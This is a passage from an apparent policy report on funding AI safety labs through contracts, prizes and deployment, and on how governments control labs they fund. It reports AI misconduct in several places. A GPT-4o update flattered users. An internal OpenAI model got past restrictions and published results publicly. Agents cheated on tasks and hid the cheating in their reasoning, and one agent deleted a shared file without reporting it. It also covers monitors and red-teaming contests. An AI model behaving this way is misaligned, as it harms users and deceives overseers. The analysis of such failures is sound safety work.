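Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays for some outside safety research on similar terms. Its Alignment Project offered awards of up to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers report on their milestones and are paid monthly in arrears, under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. When AISI named the first 60 recipients, it put the programme's total funding at £27 million, enough for little more than half a day of a leading lab's research computing. If a leading lab were paid in arrears, it would have to spend about $2 billion on research computing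 before the first month's money arrived.

### What government contracts with AI labs are worth

The best-known government contracts with frontier labs are much smaller than their headline figures. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. The four would total $800 million only if the office exercised every option, which is not guaranteed (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025).

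The $200 million is a ceiling. By the end of March 2026, the government had legally committed only $2.0 million to OpenAI's agreement, according to HigherGov, which compiles public contract records. The public record may be incomplete, since the Pentagon expanded the work to classified networks in 2026. A leading lab's research computing costs $24 billion a year, so $2.0 million would pay for about 44 minutes of it. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would cover less than half of one per cent of the cost over that period. At their ceilings, all four contracts together would pay $400 million a year, less than half the lowest estimate of a follower's annual computing costs.

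Total federal spending on AI is growing quickly. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* counts $7.2 billion in committed funds, up from $675 million two years earlier, and $91.8 billion in potential contract value. If agencies eventually spent the full potential value, it would equal nearly four years of a leading lab's spending on research computing. But the money is for AI suppliers of every kind. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that about $90 billion of it would come from the Department of Defense, so a safety lab that relied on federal contracts would in practice rely on the military.

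Military buyers may want things that a safety lab would rather not supply. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of records on the four agreements through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses that included intelligence and "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that statement. In either case, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, while a safety lab might consider some refusals essential.

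Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that all three branches could use Claude for $1 (GSA 2025). By September 2026 it was replacing expiring introductory offers with discounted pay-per-use access to ChatGPT. Companies with other customers and investors can afford to offer a model for almost nothing to win future business. A lab that relied on government contracts would have to compete with those offers.

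### Promising to buy something that does not exist

Once a company has spent heavily to develop a vaccine and build a factory, buyers can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, because the company can't recover that spending by refusing to sell. A company that expects this may never invest. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain how an advance market commitment, a binding promise made before the company invests, can solve this problem.

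The first large commitment of this kind was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme opened two years later under Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. It worked as follows:

- **The standard:** Gavi published a description of the vaccine it wanted, and an independent committee decided whether a product met it.
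- **The promise to supply:** A manufacturer agreed to provide a number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
- **The reward:** The manufacturer earned a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the doses it promised. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that offered 50 million could earn a quarter of the fund, or $375 million, as Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* explains.

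The link to supply was important because, if Gavi had only added a bonus to each dose, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. By 2020 manufacturers had supplied enough to immunise more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped to design the scheme, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. This result is encouraging, but comparing two vaccines can't rule out other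 causes.

MSF Access Campaign (2020), the medicines campaign of Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that the scheme did little to speed up research, because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. Kremer and colleagues also describe the target as close to market, with vaccines for the strains common in poor countries already in late trials. The scheme is therefore good evidence that a promise to buy can get factories built, but much weaker evidence that it can get something invented, which is what most of AI safety needs.

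Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a better precedent for invention. In July 2020 the government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only after regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna, a much smaller company that had never brought a product to market, received about $955 million towards development as well as an order for $1.5 billion. Regulators had said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, and each company tested its own on tens of thousands of volunteers. Regulators authorised both vaccines that December. Pfizer could wait for its money because it had other medicines to sell, but a lab without customers would need funding during development, as Moderna did.

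Frontier, a fund that buys carbon removal for companies such as Stripe and Google, launched in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air permanently. At the time, there were no independent registries or agreed methods for checking such removal, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Registries have since verified deliveries from all the main removal methods. AI safety would also need agreed ways to check results, and independent bodies to do the checking, before anyone could promise billions for a result.

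Frontier pays young companies between $250,000 and $1.5 million in advance for small amounts of carbon removal. More mature companies can sign contracts of roughly $10 million to $50 million, but Frontier pays them only for tons that meet every agreed criterion. Frontier's *Progress* (2026) reports that by October 2026 it had contracted to pay $679 million for 1.84 million tons. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 of those tons, or 5 per cent. In June its members, who now include Anthropic, added $915 million. Frontier will use much of it for contracts of eight to ten years, which are long enough to help suppliers finance large plants.

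### How large a prize has to be

A lab that is indifferent to risk will enter a contest only if the prize, multiplied by its chance of winning, exceeds the cost of the work. At the upper end of the estimate, a follower lab would spend about $2 billion a year on computing. If the work costs that much and has a 20 per cent chance of success, the prize must exceed $10 billion. The same rule applies to the profit from an advance market commitment.

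In practice the prize would probably have to be larger, as some simple calculations show. In the table, a "cautious" lab is one for which losing half its assets is as bad as doubling them is good.

| Who enters, at a cost of $2 billion each | Smallest prize that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| One lab, indifferent to risk | $10 billion |
| The same lab, if it wins five years after spending the money and its backers want 15 per cent a year | $20 billion |
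| One cautious lab with assets of $10 billion | $16 billion |
| One cautious lab with assets of $5 billion | $36 billion |
| Four labs, indifferent to risk, each with a separate 20 per cent chance | $14 billion |
| Four labs, indifferent to risk, that will all succeed or all fail | $40 billion |

Prizes favour companies that are already rich. The two cautious labs face the same odds, but the poorer one needs more than twice the prize because failure would cost it 40 per cent of what it owns. A lab with $100 billion would enter for a prize of $10.4 billion.

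Rivals raise the prize needed because each lab has to allow for the chance that another will win. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent, but each lab's chance of taking the prize falls to about 15 per cent. If all four depend on the same unproven idea, each lab's chance is only 5 per cent. In both cases the funder should expect to pay $8 billion, equal to the four labs' combined spending, but independent attempts are much more likely to produce a result. Kremer and colleagues likewise warn that rewarding several entrants can substantially raise the cost of reaching a distant goal, though competition may keep later prices down.

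Contestants sometimes spend far more than this rule would justify. Twenty-six teams together spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, which one of them won in 2004. Besides the prize money, they could hope for fame and a future business. An AI lab might accept a smaller prize for the same reason, but its future business would presumably be selling AI.

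Funders would have to offer $120 billion in prizes each year to support a leading lab's $24 billion of annual research computing, if the chance of success were 20 per cent. For a follower, they would have to offer $5 billion to $10 billion. Funders would pay only a fifth of these sums on average, but they would need to have the full amount ready, and contestants would have to believe that it would still be there years later.

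In *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 proposal, Delaney sees the delay in payment as an advantage because donors can keep their money invested until someone wins. A reader replied that this helps only if donors expect better returns than contestants do, because otherwise contestants will demand a larger prize to make up for the wait.

### What a buyer of AI safety could check

Buyers of vaccines and cargo flights could describe what they wanted before anyone had made it. In AI safety, this is easiest to do for equipment. Delaney's most promising candidate is a device fitted to data centres so that their chips can run finished models but cannot train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a set number of these devices, and testers could try to bypass them. But a hardware company could win that contract without training a frontier model, so the commitment would do little to replace a safety lab's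 revenue.

A buyer might also pay for a tested safety method. Delaney suggests a contest in which a weak model supervises a stronger one that researchers have trained to misbehave. The supervisor would have to catch a set share of the harmful actions using a fixed amount of computing power. A lab could meet that standard by tuning its supervisor to the test model's particular misbehavior, or by having it flag nearly everything. To prevent this, the buyer could limit false alarms, keep the final test models secret, and hold back part of the payment until the method worked on the next generation of models. An institute that already tests frontier models would be well suited to judge the contest, but its test models would misbehave only in ways that somebody had thought of.

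The same difficulty affects payment for an evaluation, a test for a dangerous ability or hidden fault. A judge can plant a fault in a model and see whether the evaluation finds it. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a similar $50,000 contest to find a secret trigger in an open-weight model. The result is easy to verify, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that emerge in training. A lab could also win payment for a test that its own models happen to pass.

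A secure model for public services would be the easiest of these to sell. A government could specify which tasks the model must perform and how well it must protect citizens' data, then hire hackers to attack it. The lab might pass the test with a model that refuses so many requests that officials stop using it, or by fixing only the weaknesses the hackers were likely to try. The lab would also depend on one customer instead of many, and might face just as much pressure to release on time.

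A technical prize requires a detailed specification of success, and Delaney doubts that anyone can write one for the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. A panel of experts could instead award billions of dollars if researchers with very different views agreed that someone had solved it, but contestants would have to trust the panel. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, a 2026 essay on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money, describes an XPRIZE contest in which the organisers changed the rules midway and the judges awarded no grand prize, although several teams had met the objective requirements. If the lab in the first row of the table thought a panel might wrongly reject half of real successes, its chance of winning would fall to 10 per cent, and the prize would have to double to $20 billion.

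Prizes can also make researchers secretive, because a lab that publishes a failed experiment or a useful tool may help a rival to win. Several labs may then waste money repeating the same work. Delaney proposes smaller interim prizes for partial results and informative failures, on condition that the winners share them. Contributors to a Pathways AI discussion suggest a similar series of milestones. Interim prizes would also help a lab's cash flow, although judges would have many more results to assess.

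The essay on the OpenAI Foundation recommends spending a few million dollars on design before promising billions. Experts would propose outcomes, estimate what each is worth, and work out with lawyers and economists how to judge them. That seems sensible, but research on how the most capable models behave would still be much harder to judge than equipment, which is the easiest of the examples to check. Such research may require a frontier lab, while equipment does not.

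### Who pays until the work succeeds

Pull funding pays only after results are delivered, so it cannot cover a lab's current spending on chips. Pfizer and GSK could wait for Gavi's money because they also sold vaccines in richer countries at far higher prices. In 2019 a US government agency paid $137 for a dose of pneumococcal vaccine that cost Gavi about $3. A lab without customers would have no such income and could fail as Rocketplane Kistler did when it could not raise its share of the funding.

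*Pulling on AI safety with money* supports involving investors, arguing that they would fund promising contestants in exchange for equity and hire good managers because they wanted to win. They would at least be pressing for the result the funder had specified. But the essay also acknowledges that such companies would pursue only what the prize rewarded and might leave once they had collected it. Investors who owned part of a lab with a valuable model could also try to get their money back by commercializing the model, particularly if another contestant won the prize.

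Established companies would need outside money least when competing for a prize. Anthropic had $131 billion in the autumn of 2026, so it could risk $2 billion on an attempt without much strain, and it could use models and equipment that its customers had already helped to pay for. An open contest might therefore add to the income of commercial labs instead of creating an alternative to them. Delaney suggests limiting some research prizes to people outside the frontier companies. That would keep the prize money away from the commercial labs, but the outsiders would still have to find their own funding for the work.

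Delaney also recommends combining prizes with grants, much as the American government combined an order with development money for Moderna. A foundation could lend a lab $2 billion and forgive the loan if the work failed. The lab would then not need investors, but the foundation would carry the same risk as with a grant. If the foundation had also funded the prize, a successful lab would repay the loan with the foundation's own money.

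## What commercial deployment teaches about safety

Customers give a lab evidence of how its models behave in real use, which philanthropic or public funding alone might not provide. OpenAI has long argued that this evidence makes its products part of its safety work. It explained in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a model. Running its models on its own service also lets the company watch for misuse and act on it.

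A later and fuller statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, bases the argument on a view of how AI will develop. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, so it at first withheld GPT-2 out of great caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument is weaker if dangerous abilities appear suddenly, as Anthropic thought some might. OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that it may have to test some future systems in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users.

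Anthropic's early case for products was more modest. In 2023 it wrote that its evidence about AI "mostly arises from computational experiments", meaning the training and testing of models. It also wanted an organisation that could quickly build the latest safety research into real systems. A lab could practise this on a free product as well as a paid one.

Deployment might reveal failures too rare for tests to catch, misuse by determined people, effects that build up over weeks or months, and mistakes in long tasks. A lab needs a different amount and kind of use to learn about each.

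### How many uses it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure happens in a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance reaches 95 per cent when n is about 3 divided by p, so a failure that happens once in a million uses takes about 3 million uses to find with that probability.

| How often the failure happens | 3,000 testers, one use each | 3,000 testers, 20 uses each | 3 million uses | 500 million uses |
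|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 100,000 | 3% | 45% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in a million | 0.3% | 6% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 100 million | Below 0.01% | 0.06% | 3% | 99% |

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If each used it only once a week, they would reach 3 million uses in about an hour. The 3,000 testers, at 20 uses a day each, would need 50 days, which is slow but something a well-funded lab could afford. A test group of this size would be nearly useless for finding failures much rarer than one in a million.

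The calculation overstates how quickly consumer products reveal failures, though, because it counts a failure as found as soon as it happens. Somebody also has to recognise it and get a report to the lab. If that happens for one failure in a hundred, a one-in-a-million failure takes 300 million uses to find. Testers whose job is to look for faults should miss far fewer. But the calculation also assumes that every use is equally likely to go wrong, and a failure that affects only one kind of person may never appear in a test group without anyone like them.

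### The flattery episode of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

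The release was complete on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about a day. Few test programmes would have revealed the problem as clearly in two days.

But OpenAI did not need the public to find this problem, because some of its expert testers had already said that the model felt slightly off. The fault was common enough that a few people noticed it just by talking to the model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the usual name for this kind of flattery, although Anthropic had listed it among the known faults of AI models two years earlier. OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who tried it first seemed to like it, and it let their reaction outweigh the testers' correct warning. It later called this the wrong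 decision.

OpenAI's first explanation, which a forum user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A company can learn little about such changes from ratings of single answers, however many it collects, but it can learn more from a trial that follows people. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may have caused the heavy use as much as resulted from it.

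That research existed a month before the update, and OpenAI admitted that it had not yet made its work on emotional reliance part of its release process. Afterwards, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

### Misuse by determined people

Deployment exposes models to real criminals and spies, whose aims and patience testers can only imitate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company had noticed the campaign in September, banned the accounts and notified organisations the group had attacked. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported on more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024.

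Testers could have established in advance that Claude was able to help with such attacks, but they could hardly have known who would try or how the attackers would fit the model into a larger operation. This is the strongest evidence that labs learn from deployment, but it comes from companies that choose which cases to publish and cannot count the misuse they failed to detect. Learning this way also left the public exposed to harm, because the attackers got into real organisations before Anthropic stopped them.

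Prizes can motivate outsiders to attack models with some of the same determination. Gray Swan, a security company, invites people to make AI models break their rules, and its relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In one round, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 157,308 of those attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

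That comes to about 219,000 attempts per model. If these had been ordinary uses, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure in a given model would have been only about 20 per cent. But contestants were searching for weaknesses, so they should find many more than the same number of ordinary users would. The contests are limited in other ways, because contestants pursue targets the organisers set, work for days instead of months, and do not stand to profit from a real crime.

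### Failures in long tasks

An AI agent that works alone for hours or days can go wrong in ways that would never appear in a short conversation. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI found such problems in a model it had made available to its staff for limited use. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. In one case it published results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company.

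OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on what had happened. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier work, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

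OpenAI counts the episode as support for gradual deployment. It supports trying a model on real work, but it involved no customers. A lab without revenue could run the same kind of trial, though a small one would be slow to find rare failures. If 300 employees each gave a model two long tasks a day, they would reach 3,000 tasks in five working days, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand tasks. For a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, they would need 5,000 working days, or about twenty years, to have the same chance.

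Keeping a model away from customers doesn't always protect outsiders. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents based on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Both failures were discovered without customers, but a lab that relied on internal trials would need very secure test environments.

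### What researchers found without customers

Customers see a model's finished work, so they tend to miss failures that look like success. Google found one such failure in its training records. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how the company's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

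To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model and gave the results in its safety report (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the run, words about cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

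Google's researchers needed the model's reasoning from throughout its training, and a second run to compare it with, to show this, and customer complaints would not have shown it however many there were.

Experiments can also control what each agent knows, which a company can't do with its customers' accounts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models to study how cheating spreads when agents share their work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Many agents copied a cheat even when its label showed that a reviewer had rejected it. Cheating might therefore keep spreading even if a company removed each cheat as customers reported it.

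Other researchers can check some of these findings with free materials. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models and training tasks to repeat Anthropic's experiment on models that learn to cheat and then misbehave in other ways. The models cheated consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests, which suggests that Anthropic's result depends partly on the models or the training.

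Outside tests also show that a large customer base does little to guarantee that a company's agents behave safely. In Gray Swan's results from December 2026, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks, and those based on Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one such failure, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

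Despite its enormous number of users, Google released a model that cheats in most of these runs. The seven models with the lowest rates are from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also have many customers. Customer feedback may have helped them, but the test can't show whether it did. It covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, which is enough to find common failures but not rare ones. Even 1,000 runs with no cheating could still be consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a thousand.

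### Use without revenue

Most people who used ChatGPT in April 2025 paid nothing for it. A lab that wants to learn from deployment needs users, but not necessarily paying ones.

A safety lab could offer a free research release and treat the computing as a research cost. At an illustrative price of 10 cents each, 3 million conversations would cost $300,000. If they were long agent tasks at an illustrative $10 each, they would cost $30 million, or 1.5 to 3 per cent of a follower's yearly computing bill. These figures suggest that a lab could pay for millions of uses without straining its budget. Gray Swan's prizes have averaged roughly 12 cents per conversation across the 8.5 million conversations in its contests since 2024.

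Free users would mostly ask short questions, and few businesses would trust an experimental agent with their accounts or software. The lab could not safely offer its most dangerous models to everyone. If it published the weights instead, it could no longer see how people used them. Even with free use, the lab could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, because its staff might still judge a model by how much people liked it.

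Work in public services would fill some of these gaps. Schools, hospitals and tax offices could use a model every day for years, and researchers could compare offices with and without it. That would be a good way to study gradual effects, such as staff no longer checking the model's answers. Researchers would learn little about criminal use or about the private conversations in which flattery does most harm. Confidentiality rules might also keep the lab from reading the most informative cases.

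**Shared incident data** would let a lab learn from failures in other developers' products. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, is an early example, with 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. Of these, 622 describe destructive actions and 121 describe severe harm. The project gathers the reports from public posts and sorts them with an AI model, but nobody has verified them. The total number of uses is also unknown, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Only 6 per cent of them involve cheating on tasks, perhaps because users seldom notice it.

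Companies hold much better records of incidents than the public does, and a law could make them report the serious ones. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) defined a "critical safety incident" and proposed covering developers that use a great deal of computing and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A well-funded lab without customers would meet the spending condition and so have the same duties as its commercial rivals. Even complete reports would cover only the incidents companies had noticed.

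A lab could also **pay for access to other companies' usage records**. These would include determined misuse on a scale that a free release could not match. But the seller might withhold records that would embarrass it or help a competitor. The records would also describe the seller's models and safeguards, which may fail differently from the lab's own. The lab couldn't change the seller's model and rerun the task to see whether the failure disappeared, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. And the lab would still depend on somebody else to run a commercial product.

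### Whose problems a lab hears about

Usage records are biased toward the problems customers report, and the bias grows when a lab depends on those customers for revenue. A few large customers supply much of Anthropic's revenue, and any company would look first at what such customers complain about. They will report an agent that deletes their files or refuses reasonable work, but they have less reason to report a model that helps them mislead their own clients. People who enjoy flattery rarely complain about it, and fraud victims usually have no account with the lab whose model the fraudster used.

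Selling to more customers does little to correct this. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a person in a mental health crisis, and that the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 such conversations. The failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so the company needs about 30 million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A lab that studied crisis conversations directly would need only about 30,000. It could work with clinics and volunteers who had recovered, or pay clinicians to play patients, although acted conversations would miss some of what real ones contain.

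A donor or public agency could pay for that work even if the people concerned would never be profitable customers. But a lab can only do it for groups and dangers that somebody has thought of. The lab would still need millions of varied uses to find the others, and staff who read the warnings and have the authority to stop a release.

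## How governments could control a lab they fund

A government that funds a lab can decide whether it survives, who leads it, what its researchers may publish and how its models must behave. Some of these powers come with the funding, but others apply to any lab under the government's jurisdiction, whether or not it has ever taken public money.

### Yearly budgets

Most legislatures vote on spending every year, so they can end a project by declining to renew its funding. The US Congress did this to the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas. By October 1993 the government had spent about $2 billion, and contractors had dug roughly 23 kilometres of an 87-kilometre tunnel. The expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to nearly $12 billion. The House of Representatives voted 282 to 143 to stop the project, and Congress then provided $640 million to close it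 down.

Congress cut the physicists' funding to reduce the deficit, not because of anything they had done. An AI lab could also lose its budget through no fault of its own. That could do more harm than an abandoned tunnel, because a lab that closed suddenly might leave behind dangerous models with nobody to guard them.

A government can also end grants partway through. By June 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had ended about 2,100 grants totaling $9.5 billion, according to a protest letter from its staff. Many of the grants concerned subjects the Trump administration disliked, such as diversity, or went to universities it was fighting. A judge ordered NIH to restore some of them. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let NIH withhold about $783 million while the case continued, because researchers seeking grant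 money probably had to sue in a different court.

That month President Trump also ordered agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to add terms letting the government end a grant whenever it chose. A safety lab funded on those terms would risk losing its grant if it published evidence that a model the government relied on was unsafe.

### Appointments

Whoever appoints a lab's director can influence the lab's decisions without giving written orders. Susan Monarez ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for less than a month in 2025 before the White House dismissed her. She told a Senate committee that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had demanded that she approve vaccine recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists. Kennedy denied asking for advance approval. He had already replaced all 17 members of the committee that writes the recommendations.

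The director of a safety lab would have to judge whether a worrying test result should delay a model. A director who expected to be fired for delaying one might accept weaker evidence of safety, and staff might stop reporting bad news. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because the tests could continue unchanged.

### Classification

Secrecy laws let a government control who works on a project and what they can tell others. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. He lost his influence over nuclear policy, and the government did not void the decision until 2022.

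Some AI research results should be secret, such as instructions for breaking into computer networks. But if a government classified a lab's work broadly, outside researchers couldn't check its safety methods and other developers couldn't learn from its failures. Many foreign researchers also couldn't work there. Getting permission to do secret work can take a long time, even for a willing company. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance.

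### Conditions on research and model behaviour

Funders can stop research without forbidding it. In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control", and took away $2.6 million, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before. The law still allowed research on gun injuries, but the CDC largely stopped funding it. Congress did not provide dedicated money again until the 2020 budget. A lab barred from promoting AI regulation might likewise stop looking for dangers that would justify regulation.

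Funding conditions can also cover a model's outputs. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A government could impose the same standards on a lab it funded, and the lab's researchers might then have to spend time training models to satisfy officials.

American courts limit the conditions that the government can attach to its funding. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the government may control speech within a programme it funds, and in 2013 that it may not use a grant to dictate what the recipient says outside that programme. The 2013 ruling would give little protection to a lab whose entire work was the funded programme.

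### Procurement terms and the Pentagon dispute

A government that buys a lab's models can also set the terms of use. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

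On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

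The government argued that soldiers cannot depend on a supplier that might interfere with their work. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during military operations. He also said that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to a restriction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects more broadly to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

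On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. By then the government had changed its argument to say it feared Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

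Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review. On 25 September that court upheld the designation 2–1. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, regardless of its motive, so openly enforcing a contract's restrictions can be enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant only deceptive and subversive acts.

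The appeals court majority also accepted Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the evidence that it might be unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If a safety lab sells to the military, training its model to refuse harmful requests could therefore help the government justify excluding the lab.

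Neither side has won outright. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided the other case. Earlier rulings had split the same way, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that in practice the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic while other agencies could keep using Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

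On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

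### Export rules and Fable 5

Export controls let a government restrict who can use a model even if the government has neither funded nor bought it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users lost access, including those in allied countries. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

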